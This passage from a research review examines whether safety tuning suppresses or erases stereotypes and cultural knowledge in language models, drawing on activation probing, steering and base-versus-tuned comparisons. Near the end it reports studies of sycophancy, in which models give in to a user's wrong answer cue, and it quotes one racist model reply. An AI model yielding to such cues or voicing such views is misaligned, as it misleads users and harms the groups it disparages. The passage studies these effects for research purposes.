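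The persona test isn't explicit in the same sense as Bai and colleagues' benchmarks either. It names the group openly but asks for a political opinion, not a judgment of the group. A small effect could mean that the model has no political stereotype of French speakers, or that post-training taught it to keep its usual opinions in any role. Löhr and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation for the Llama models, whose answers changed least.

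### One set of answers, several explanations

An implicit score reveals little about a model's internal state, as an experiment by Apsel and Jones shows. They gave newer models Bai and colleagues' word association test on 15 of its stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Turning on reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181, but hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.462 to 0.461).

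Reasoning is a setting in Claude Opus 4.1, so the model's weights, and whatever they encode about the groups, were the same in both tests. The score still fell by more than two-thirds. If a safety team had released the second version as a new model, people might have concluded from the same scores that training had erased the stereotypes.

Apsel and Jones offer two explanations. Reasoning may bring in egalitarian values from the start, or the model may first arrive at the stereotyped answer and then suppress it. They also tested words like "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near words for bad things, such as "damage". Reasoning didn't significantly change how models paired these words, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general, which is consistent with either explanation.

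The usual finding, a fair explicit answer and a stereotyped implicit one, is just as ambiguous. These invented percentages show how often a model might give the stereotyped answer before and after tuning:

| What happened | Base, explicit | Base, implicit | Tuned, explicit | Tuned, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning suppressed the stereotype in direct answers | 60% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| The gap existed before tuning | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
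| Tuning stopped the model from noticing the group in word lists | 60% | 50% | 5% | 80% |

A researcher who tests only the tuned model sees 5% and 80% in all three cases. The second case is quite plausible, because a base model learns from a lot of text whose writers reject stereotypes when discussing them openly but repeat them elsewhere. In the third case, the model treats "black" in a word list as a color, so it doesn't apply whatever it learned about treating races equally.

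Giving the same tests to matched versions of a model, such as base and tuned Llama 3, would distinguish these cases. But even the pattern in the first row doesn't prove suppression, because tuning might have reorganized the stereotype so that it still affects word pairing but not direct answers. Outputs also can't show what survey answer a model would have given if it hadn't refused, although its activations when it refuses may still contain an answer.

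## What internal evidence suggests suppression?

If a model refuses to estimate what Egyptians think about homosexuality, the refusal doesn't show whether the model has an internal estimate. Similarly, if a model treats Black and white loan applicants equally, its decisions don't show whether it represents race but doesn't use it, or never learned to associate race with credit.

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals of this kind, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied loan decisions. Both conclude that post-training mainly suppresses what a model represents instead of erasing it. Zahraei and colleagues used persona prompts and compared several training stages of the same models, but they probed activations only in post-trained versions. Tripathy and Buckmann changed the applicants'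 names instead of using personas, and they didn't look inside any base model either.

### Survey questions about 16 countries

Zahraei and colleagues gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index and compared the models' answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They asked each question in three ways. A neutral prompt mentioned no identity. A persona prompt told the model to imagine being, say, Egyptian, and an observer prompt asked how an average Egyptian would respond.

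Of the 864 questions, 29 were classed as sensitive because safety tuning commonly targets their topics, which include homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Another 47 were classed as harmless, such as one about how important family is, and the other 788 fell in between. Models that had completed post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

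The wording of the prompt affected how often models refused to answer. Averaged over all 26 models, the refusal rate for sensitive questions in English was 24.1% with a persona, 21.8% with the neutral prompt and 17.6% with the observer prompt. A model may take the persona prompt as a request to voice a contentious opinion, and the observer prompt as a factual question about other people's opinions.

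Observer prompts also brought the models' answers closer to each country's average. But they moved the models' probabilities slightly further from the full distribution of people's answers. This happened because the models put more weight on the average answer and left out more of the disagreement, which is roughly how they should respond to a prompt about an "average Egyptian."

Base models gained almost nothing from the observer prompt. Zahraei and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt works by getting around refusals, which base models haven't learned. But base models also follow instructions badly, so they might have ignored the difference between the prompts.

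### Reading an answer from a refusal

A refusal often begins with "I", as in "I cannot answer this", but the digits of the answer scale also had some probability of coming first. Zahraei and colleagues keep only the digits, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and use them to calculate the average digit.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4. The model gives "I" a probability of 96%, and gives the four digits 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.0% and 0.2%. Together the digits have 2%, so the rescaled probabilities are 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%. The withheld answer is

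0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.6.

To score an answer, the researchers use

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − people's average answer| / (highest option − lowest option).

If Egyptians' average answer is 2.5, the withheld answer scores 1 − 0.1/3 ≈ 0.97.

These probabilities come from the end of the network. They show which digit would be most likely if the output had to be a digit, rather than what earlier layers represent about Egyptians.

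As a check, Zahraei and colleagues compared the most probable digit with the written answer on questions that the models did answer, and the two matched 92.5% of the time. Refusals can't be checked this way, because they contain no written answer and the digits may share only a tiny part of the probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities are a poor guide to what post-trained models write, especially where a sensitive topic makes refusal likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) describes a set of 895 test questions, all of which a model refused for safety reasons. A method that uses only the first token would still have given the model a score on them.

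### Are the withheld answers better?

On the sensitive questions, the withheld answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models wrote. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 post-trained models and in none of the three base models. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto". On their account, the model has formed a good estimate of public opinion, but safety tuning stops it from stating that estimate.

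The two averages aren't fully comparable, because a withheld answer can be a fraction such as 2.6, while a written answer is normally a whole number. In the example above, the model's most probable digit is 3. If it had written "3", its accuracy would have been only 0.83, even with the same digit probabilities.

Models also refuse some questions more than others. Egyptians' average answer on whether terrorism is justifiable is 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is easy to guess. If models refuse more often when the answer is easy to guess, their withheld answers will look more accurate even if refusal is unrelated to what they have learned.

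Zahraei and colleagues addressed both problems by comparing refusals and answers to the same question, using the average digit for both. The withheld answers still did better, by 0.025 (p = 0.025). This is the best evidence for the veto, but it comes from 29 questions and pools the models. Models that refuse often contribute a disproportionate share of the refusals, and they may simply estimate public opinion better than models that usually answer.

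A comparison within each model avoids this but gave weaker results. In 17 post-trained models with enough refusals, the researchers compared the full distribution over the digits with the distribution of people's answers. The withheld distribution was closer in 11 of them. If there were no difference, a result at least that favorable would occur about one time in six.

The gap is also small compared with the effect of relabeling the scale. For one model, Tulu 3 8B, Zahraei and colleagues swapped the labels at the two ends of each scale and corrected for the swap. The accuracy of the withheld answer to a given question changed by 0.147 on average. They argue that these errors go both ways, so they use the measure only for averages over many questions. But the swap raised the average accuracy by 0.070, more than twice the gap. A preference for certain digits could therefore affect the measured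 accuracy as much as any information the model has about a country.

The researchers also had three language models rate how sensitive all 864 questions were. The most sensitive quarter, 222 questions including the original 29, had an average gap of zero. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto applies only to the narrow set of topics that safety tuning targets. That may be right, and the withheld distributions were still somewhat closer to people's on the larger set. But the effect in the original 29 questions could also be partly luck, since it disappears in the larger set. Testing new questions on the same seven topics would help show how much of it was luck.

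The program that detected refusals made many mistakes, and human reviewers found an actual answer in 27.2% of a sample of 500 supposed refusals. These mistakes were less serious than they might seem, because the gap grew slightly, from 0.025 to 0.030, when Zahraei and colleagues left out the doubtful cases.

### Do the withheld answers contain knowledge about a country?

A model with no relevant information could still score fairly well. If it gave all four digits the same probability, its withheld answer would be 2.5, which would be exactly right in the example. Always choosing the midpoint scores at least 0.5, and would average 0.75 if countries' averages were spread evenly over the scale. An accuracy of 0.718 is therefore not impressive by itself.

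The distributions over the digits might also be flatter when models refuse. Models tend to predict too much agreement within a group, so a flatter distribution could be closer to people's answers without containing more information about the group. Comparing the withheld distributions with equally flat ones that don't depend on the country would show whether this explains the result.

In a related test, Zahraei and colleagues checked whether a withheld distribution gave more weight to the most popular answer in the country named in the prompt than to the most popular answers in other countries. Most models scored at or slightly above zero, so the withheld answers contain only weak information about the particular country. The written answers weren't very specific to the country either. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions when prompted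 in English and on 66.5% when prompted in Arabic. The withheld answers may be closer to a general idea of Middle Eastern opinion than to knowledge of what people in a particular country, such as Egypt, think.

With persona prompts, the withheld answers to sensitive questions were more accurate than the written ones, but with observer prompts they were less accurate. Zahraei and colleagues expected this reversal. They argue that observer prompts get models to state their good estimates, so the estimates still withheld are mostly bad. In one of their examples, the Arabic-focused model ALLaM refused to say, as a Qatari, whether it would support a woman as president or prime minister. When asked as an observer, it chose option 2, which matched the real average of 2.0.

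These examples were picked because the answers were good, so they can't show how often this happens. A better test would check whether a model's withheld answers were more accurate on all the questions it refused as a persona but answered as an observer than on the questions it refused in both roles.

A model can get a country wrong by answering badly as well as by refusing to answer. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions into 11 that models often refuse but answer well when they do answer, 9 that they answer readily but badly, and 9 without a serious problem. They attribute the first group to suppression and the second to poor representation. But they sorted the questions using only refusal rates and the accuracy of written answers, not the answers the models withheld. The topics also divide less neatly than the paper suggests. It describes the models as reasonably accurate on LGBTQ+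 questions and bad on gender equality, but their average accuracy was 0.58 on both.

A model can also leave knowledge out of its answers without refusing to answer. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found that knowledge of mythology was easier to recover from the activations of 18 open models than from their answers. A gap between activations and answers therefore need not result from safety tuning.

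### What happened during training?

For some models, Zahraei and colleagues could compare versions saved at different stages of training. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on sensitive questions, with persona prompts in English:

| Stage | Refused | Accuracy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After training on example responses | 9.3% | 0.599 |
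| After training on preferences | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After training with rewards for correct answers | 35.7% | 0.667 |

After the first stage of post-training, the refusal rate rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the accuracy of the written answers rose and then stayed level. The base model's "refusals" are probably just replies that didn't contain an answer. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that post-training added a filter without damaging what the model represents.

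Accuracy could have held up because the model stopped answering the questions it found hardest. To check this, the researchers looked only at questions that all four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo answered. Accuracy on those questions still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training, so post-training didn't damage the answers that the model kept giving. But this result doesn't cover the questions the model started to refuse, which are the ones that matter here. Researchers could compare what the model wrote for those questions before it learned to refuse with what it withheld afterward. A match for each question and country would be much better evidence of suppression.

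The base model's accuracy of 0.477 is worse than always choosing the midpoint. The model may have known a lot about public opinion and been bad at answering survey questions, but its answers don't show that knowledge, so they provide little evidence that later training suppressed good estimates.

Zahraei and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven post-trained models to predict how countries differ on the same question. In early layers, the probes explained 6% to 14% of the variation. In late layers, the score became negative, which the researchers interpret as the network reversing the cultural information. But a negative score means only that a probe predicted worse than the average would have, which can also happen if the information is missing or the probe has learned noise. Missing information would point toward erasure, and the researchers accept that suppression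 and erasure may both occur. They didn't probe any base models, so the same decline could exist before post-training.

Their work with sparse autoencoders is also less conclusive than it first appears. In Tulu 3 8B, they found a feature that was active on 28.6% of sensitive prompts and none of the harmless ones. They then trained 30 autoencoders from different random starting points and chose the feature in each that best singled out the sensitive questions. Switching that feature off raised the digit predicted from a middle layer by 0.292 on average. But the effect was positive in only 16 of the 30 runs, so the average depends on a few large increases. A higher digit also isn't necessarily more accurate, and it doesn't mean the model refuses less.

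Switching off the feature never affected responses to harmless questions, but it couldn't have affected them if the feature wasn't active on those prompts. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training created the feature, because they also found such a feature in the version of the model saved right after that stage. However, they didn't run the same test on the version saved before preference training. Similar features in OLMo and Llama had no reliable effect.

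Intervening on refusal itself changed whether two models answered, which is stronger evidence that the refusals block an answer. But some digit is always more probable than the others, so getting a model to answer doesn't show that it had encoded the correct one.

### Equal treatment in mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for suppression in a task without refusals. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. They gave the applications to Gemma 3 12B, a post-trained model with 48 layers, and made it choose between A (approve) and B (deny).

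The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants in a pair differently only 22 times, approving just the white-named applicant 12 times and just the Black-named one 10 times. It approved applications with higher credit scores more often, so it wasn't choosing at random.

To see whether the names made a difference inside the model, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the activations at the last token of each application. For each layer, they calculated the average difference

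μ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ,Black − hᵢ,white),

where hᵢ,Black and hᵢ,white are the activations for the two applications in pair i, and N is the number of pairs. If the differences in two pairs are (3, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels the rest.

The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race from layer to layer and removes it just before answering. But activations as a whole grow as layers add to them. This probably accounts for much of the increase between layers 24 and 46, since μ was about 1% of the size of the activations at both.

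### Steering with the difference

A difference between activations doesn't have to affect decisions. To find out whether this one could, the researchers added it to the activations at one layer at a time:

new activations = old activations + d × α × μ.

Setting d = 1 moves an application toward those with Black names, and d = −1 moves it toward those with white names. The strength α went up to 40. The experiment used 100 pairs. The model had originally approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names in these pairs.

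| Applications | Steered toward | Result in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Black names | At full strength, the model denied nearly all |
| Black names, approved | White names | Few or no changes |
| White names, denied | Black names | Few or no changes |
| Black names, denied | White names | Few or no changes |

Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a hidden bias that the model's decisions don't reveal, but there may be a simpler explanation. If μ contains a push toward denial, adding it can turn approvals into denials but can't change the decision on applications the model already denies. Subtracting it pushes toward approval, which makes no difference to applications the model already approves.

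Subtracting μ should help the remaining group, denied applicants with Black names. But credit scores went as low as 300, and the model started to approve applicants only at around 600, so many of those it denied were far from approval. For example, if steering changes the margin between A and B by 3, it can flip an approval with a margin of 2 but not a denial with a margin of 8. Comparing approvals and denials with equally narrow margins would show whether any asymmetry remains.

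Even on this simpler account, moving toward Black names means moving toward denial, which would be a worrying association. But the result didn't generalize. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and steering flipped decisions most easily for applicants with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering made the model incoherent. Steering along any direction in the activations is likely to shift decisions slightly toward approval or denial, so with two usable models that disagree, the association could be accidental.

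### How good is the placebo?

To test whether any difference between names would produce the same result, the researchers ran a placebo, repeating the procedure with pairs in which both names were white or both were Black. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it flipped far fewer approvals. They conclude that the original effect requires names from different racial groups.

However, a shorter vector also gives a weaker push at the same α, so for a fair comparison the placebo should have been scaled up to the original vector's length. There may also be a more basic problem with how the placebo pairs were chosen. The original pairs always had names from one list on one side and names from another list on the other. If both names in a pair are instead random picks from the same list, the two sides don't differ consistently, and the differences mostly cancel out.

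A stronger placebo would use two fixed lists of white names, such as names typical of older and younger people, and always subtract the same list from the other. Names also suggest age and class, which could matter to a lender. If lists that differ in age or class produced an equally powerful vector, there would be less reason to attribute the effect to race.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for features that represent race. They ranked the features by how strongly their activity depended on the group of names, after allowing for the financial details. The top features had no recognizable connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race is spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. It is also possible that the model didn't represent race much at the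 point where it made its decision, and that μ mostly reflects other things about the names.

### Is such strong steering realistic?

With α = 1, steering adds the average difference that a Black name makes to the activations. Changing the name shifts the activations by about the same amount, so the researchers' comparison of approval rates already shows what steering does at that strength. Changing the name had almost no effect. The model reversed its decision in just 22 of 1,500 pairs, about equally often in each direction.

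At α = 40, steering adds 40 times that difference. Since μ is about 1% as large as the activations, the addition is about 40% of their size. Changing a name would not alter the activations that much. The result shows that the model's decision can respond to this direction if the addition is large enough. It doesn't show that the effect is suppressed at normal strength, because a small difference may have little effect even without suppression. Steering at the same strength with the difference between two counties, which the applications also mention, would show whether μ has an unusually large effect.

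Tripathy and Buckmann got stronger results when they took μ from late layers and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, the model denied every white-named applicant it had previously approved at α = 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry information that matters to the decision. But the late vectors are much longer, so adding them at the same α changes the activations more. They would need to scale the vectors to the same length before comparing them.

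Steering with average differences can also be erratic. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that it often shifts a model's behavior the wrong way. Small parts of the vector, making up 1% to 5% of its squared length, lay in directions where a tiny change can cause large, unpredictable swings. Removing those parts hardly changed the vector but made the model's response much less erratic. Repeating the mortgage experiment with a vector cleaned up this way would help check which way the decisions flip.

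*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves more generally that, under some technical assumptions, steering almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt could produce exactly. Each prompt leads to one point in activation space, and these points are so sparse that adding a vector to one practically never lands on another. Success at steering a model is therefore not evidence that a prompt could get the same result. But the proof covers both tiny and huge additions, so it doesn't show whether α = 40 is less realistic than α = 1. A prompt might also come close enough to a steered state to produce the same decision.

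### Did tuning cause the pattern?

Even if Gemma represents race without using it, the base model might do the same. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the base model approved every application, whatever the credit score. They suspect this reflects a bias toward the letter A, which is more common in text than B. They didn't compare its activations with those of the post-trained model, and they say the role of tuning remains unclear.

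The researchers could still compare the two models, since calculating μ in the base model doesn't require it to make a sensible decision. To study its decisions, they could swap the letters in half of the prompts so that a preference for A would cancel out. So far, there is no evidence that the model was biased before tuning. If the base model favored white applicants and the post-trained model didn't, there would at least be a bias that tuning could have suppressed.

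Deng and colleagues did compare the layers of base and post-trained models in their study of stories like the one about the babysitters. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to the activations of earlier layers to see which answer those layers favor. For each of three post-trained models, they chose 30 stories in which the evidence supported "yes" but the model answered "no". A middle layer already favored "yes" in 97% of these cases in Gemma 3 27B, 87% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral 7B. The shift toward "no" in later layers was much larger in the post-trained models than in their base models.

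This looks like suppression in the last layers, and it is closer to the right comparison than anything in the mortgage study. But the researchers chose stories that the post-trained models got wrong, so the base models would probably do better on them even if they made just as many mistakes overall. Including stories that only the base models got wrong would make the comparison fair. None of the control stories showed a switch from "yes" to "no", but that doesn't add much evidence because the researchers chose them for their final answer of "yes".

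In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four post-trained models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When forced to guess, the models called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male. Yet in the middle layers, the activations for these pictures were closer to words such as "woman" and "mother" than to "man" and "father". This female association faded or reversed in the last layers.

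The base version of one of the models, Qwen2-VL 7B, shows the same late decline in a milder form. In that model, safety tuning seems to have strengthened a pattern that was already there. This result may not apply to persona prompts, because it concerns pictures and the decline didn't appear when the model read only the names of occupations.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) did the tuning themselves in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, which avoided uncertainty about the cause. They further trained three post-trained models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. Before and after this training, they gave the models neutral prompts such as "My friend is a nurse", counted how often the continuations made the friend a man or a woman, and measured how far the activations leaned toward "woman" or "man". The continuations became less stereotyped,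 but the activations still separated occupations by gender more than random directions would.

This is more direct evidence of suppression, because the researchers compared the same models before and after training aimed at the bias. It doesn't show the effect of ordinary safety tuning, since the models had already had it before the comparison. Some of the information that remains after training may also be harmless, because a model can encode the fact that most nurses are women without treating a particular nurse as female by default.

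The stereotypes came back when Bouchouchi and colleagues asked the tuned models to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time". So the models could still produce them, but an unbiased model with some knowledge of history would also do so given that request.

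## What internal evidence suggests changed representations?

If safety tuning only blocked certain outputs, the activations for a word like "black" should be much the same before and after tuning, at least until shortly before the answer. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's activations on the same text before and after training. The studies that do so find differences, though mostly at the position where the model produces its answer. Only one of them used persona prompts, and it examined harmful fine-tuning instead of safety tuning.

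### When "black" could be a color

Post-trained models reject stereotypes when researchers ask about them directly, but they still pair words in stereotyped ways on word association tests. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation by comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.

They wrote 9,232 prompts. An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The matching explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that one color word is more related to the grenade and the other to the walkman. Other prompts use words about guilt or unpleasantness instead of weapons. The table gives the share of answers from the 70-billion-parameter models that linked "black" with the bad word:

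| Test | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would give 50% on the implicit test. So post-training seems to have removed most of the explicit bias while making the implicit bias much worse.

Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training trained the model to avoid racial bias, but only when it represents the topic as race. In a bare word list, the model represents "black" and "white" as colors, so it doesn't suppress the association. Two other results from the post-trained model fit this account. When the prompt instructed the model to consider the words purely as colors, its implicit score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, the score fell to 38.5%, which is below chance.

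If the model represents the words as colors, though, the result may not be a racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for judging harm, since a person who reads "black – guilty" can't inspect the activations behind it, but it is a poor test of what the model has learned about Black people, because English also links the color with guilt and danger. The better their color explanation fits, the weaker the 91.4% is as evidence of a stereotype. In Bai and colleagues' larger study, GPT-4's bias likewise disappeared when surnames replaced the two words.

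The base model's 49.6% on the explicit test may also be chance. A model that picked "agree" or "disagree" at random would score about 50%. So would a model that agreed with everything, if half of the statements linked "black" with the bad word. Averages can hide this kind of behavior. When Laubrock asked the base version of OLMo 2 whether a human or an AI had written some short messages, the model answered "AI" for 89% of them with the options in one order and for none with the options in the other. The average is about 45%, although the model was largely following the order of the options. If base Llama was doing something similar, post-training taught it to disagree with such statements rather than reducing an existing bias.

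The rise in the implicit score has a similar problem. Base models follow instructions badly, so base Llama may have had the same association and applied it less often. If it answered two-thirds of the prompts at random and the rest like the post-trained model, it would score

(2/3 × 50%) + (1/3 × 91.4%) ≈ 64%,

which is what it did score.

### What do the activations for "black" encode?

To look inside, Sun and colleagues switched to the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They asked each model whether a placeholder word referred to race or color. Then they replaced the placeholder's activations with those for "black" or "white" from one of the bias prompts, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For race, the average change is

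ΔP(race) = (1/L) Σ [P_ℓ(race) − P₀(race)],

where P₀ is the probability before patching, P_ℓ is the probability after patching in activations from layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all L layers. The change for color works the same way, and

race-blind score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race).

If patching raises the probability of "color" by 0.15 on average and lowers that of "race" by 0.04, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that the activations favor color over race, and a negative score means the reverse.

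| Words in the bias prompt | Post-trained, implicit | Post-trained, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same, described as colors | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the post-trained model's word lists, "black" and "white" score the same whether or not the prompt describes them as colors. The names are strongly associated with race, so post-training hasn't erased the concept. If the base model connected the ambiguous words with race more often, post-training would have reorganized the information, so that the model still has it but the same words no longer evoke it.

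The base model's scores don't establish that post-training changed how the model represents these words. Sun and colleagues take its near-zero scores to mean that it represents the race and color meanings about equally. But it also scores near zero for names such as "DeShawn", which have no color meaning. A simpler explanation is that the base model is bad at answering the question about race and color, whatever activations it receives. If so, the table only describes how the post-trained model represents the words.

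The explanation is meant to account for a gap between fair explicit answers and biased implicit ones in the 70B model. But the post-trained 8B model had an explicit bias of 61.1%, so it showed little of the caution that the explanation depends on. Its activations therefore can't show why that caution fails in word lists.

Sun and colleagues also had the models describe their own activations. They inserted the activations for "black" or "white" into an interpretation prompt, then counted the replies about race. The average count fell from 96.4 in the base model to 24.8 in the post-trained one for implicit prompts, and from 129.6 to 51.9 for explicit prompts. The drop might mean that the post-trained model represents race less often. It might equally mean that post-training made the model less likely to write about race, even when its activations represent it. Any such effect was incomplete,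 because one of the post-trained 70B model's replies was "I'm not a racist, but I'm a white supremacist."

### Making the model read the words as race

If the post-trained model is biased because it represents "black" and "white" as colors, making it represent them as races should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took the activations for the two words from the text "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the implicit prompts, ten neighboring layers at a time. In the post-trained 8B model, this lowered the implicit score from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32.

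This is causal evidence that how the model interprets the words matters. It also suggests that interpretation is only part of the explanation, because the model still linked "black" with the bad word much more often than expected by chance.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After the researchers trained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly refer to race, the implicit score fell to 42.4%. But the examples also taught the model that racial bias is a problem, and this alone could make its pairings more careful. One example answers a question about the workplace by saying that Black and white employees experience policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Training on examples that use the words for race without mentioning discrimination, such as census figures, would test whether learning the racial meaning is enough to lower the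 score.

Training only layers 1 to 20 lowered the score to 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for layers 21 to 32. This fits the idea that a word's meaning is determined in the earlier layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the early group has 20 layers and the late group has 12.

### The text and the answer

In Laubrock's study of authorship, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. The study isn't about social groups and uses no personas, but its advantages are that every question has a correct answer and that the measurements cover both the text the model reads and the position where it answers. The study measures sensitivity, d′, which is 0 when a judge can't tell the two kinds of text apart and negative when it tends to get them the wrong way around.

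Probes distinguished the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was often close to zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by another 0.34 on average.

Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. At the positions of the text, this switch lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the layers. Probes trained on the post-trained model itself could still recover the information there, although in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one kind of text than before post-training. Post-training therefore mostly reorganized the information at the answer position, with some loss.

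The result at the text positions is good partly because the material was easy. Many of those probes already had the maximum score, so they couldn't detect a small change. The short messages were harder, and the largest loss for any model on them was 0.16, which is reassuring.

Laubrock found a similar result on authorship by copying activations between versions of two models. Apertus, a Swiss open model, had a d′ of 0.43 on the textbook summaries as a base model and −0.04 after training on example responses. At layer 16 of 32, copying the base model's activations for the text into the trained version made no real difference, but copying those for the question and answer cue after the text restored d′ to 0.41.

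But training sometimes also changes how a model represents the text itself. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations carried part of the difference between the two versions. A separate test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe could perfectly distinguish true statements from false ones in the base version of OLMo 2, but the model's answers made little use of this information until training on example responses improved them. Laubrock copied only the trained model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12, which transferred 82% of the improvement.

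In a persona prompt, the words "Asian woman" correspond to the text in the study, and the choice of an adjective corresponds to the verdict. The study gives a reason to expect large changes where the model chooses the adjective, but less reason to expect its representation of the words to be stable. Laubrock found no requests to judge authorship in the training data of OLMo 2 or a sample of the data for Apertus, so post-training did not teach that task directly. But safety training often covers social groups, and this could affect what a model computes as soon as it reads a group's name.

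### Group labels in hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, directly compared how base and post-trained models treat social groups by having them choose between two résumés that stated each applicant's race, gender and disability status. Across 20 post-trained models, being a woman raised the odds of selection by about 13% and being Black by about 8%, while a disability lowered them by about 6%.

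In ten matched pairs of models, post-training made the effects of gender and race about five times as large, and the effect of disability two and a half times as large. These multiples are large partly because base models hardly respond to anything in a résumé. The weights on qualifications such as education and experience also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their earlier size, so most of the change for women and Black applicants looks like a general increase in sensitivity to the résumé. The penalty for disability grew less than the weights on qualifications, so it shrank relative to them.

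The researchers then looked inside Olmo 3 32B. They changed one label for the first applicant, for example from male to female, and recorded the activations at the last token. For each layer they calculated

effect = average of (h_changed − h_original) · (u₁ − u₂),

where h stands for the activations with and without the changed label, and u₁ and u₂ are the lists of numbers that the network's final step uses to score the answers "1" and "2". A positive effect means that the label pushes the model toward the first applicant. Subtracting the base model's effect from the post-trained model's gives the shift due to post-training.

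The shift was close to zero in the early layers. By the last layer it had reached +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. This matches the decisions, and disability also had the lowest average shift in two other pairs of models. But the calculation only detects information that already points toward an answer. It would hardly register a change in how an early layer represents disabled people, because the model hasn't yet turned that information into a choice between "1" and "2". The near-zero shifts in early layers are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed there.

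Wang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the training data. Of 110,295 safety examples used for Olmo 3, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability, and the gap is wider among examples that advocate equal standing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three groups in one data set. Training copies of the base model with more examples about disability would test it.

### A direction that was barely there before

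Post-training could also change how strongly a model reacts to hints in a prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven kinds of misleading cue in five families of models. One cue is a user saying "I think the answer is C" when C is wrong. Others include worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply from the model. None of the cues concerns social groups, and "bias" here means following the cue.

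The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. They averaged the activations at the last position over cases where the model gave in to the cue, then subtracted the average over cases where it resisted. On questions from other data sets, they measured how often the resulting direction ranked a case of giving in above a case of resisting. The average was 0.69 to 0.82 in the post-trained models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Subtracting the direction from the activations also corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the cues had caused, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

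Most base models rarely gave in. Llama 3.1 8B did so 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after post-training. These base models had too few cases to compute a direction, so Gupta and colleagues sorted the prompts by how the post-trained model responded and checked whether the base model's activations could distinguish the two sets. In the four families where the base model rarely gave in, the activations could distinguish them, but the cue improved the ranking by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the same questions without it. The post-trained models beat a random direction by 0.20 to 0.31. From this comparison, the researchers conclude that post-training amplifies the direction "three- to fivefold".

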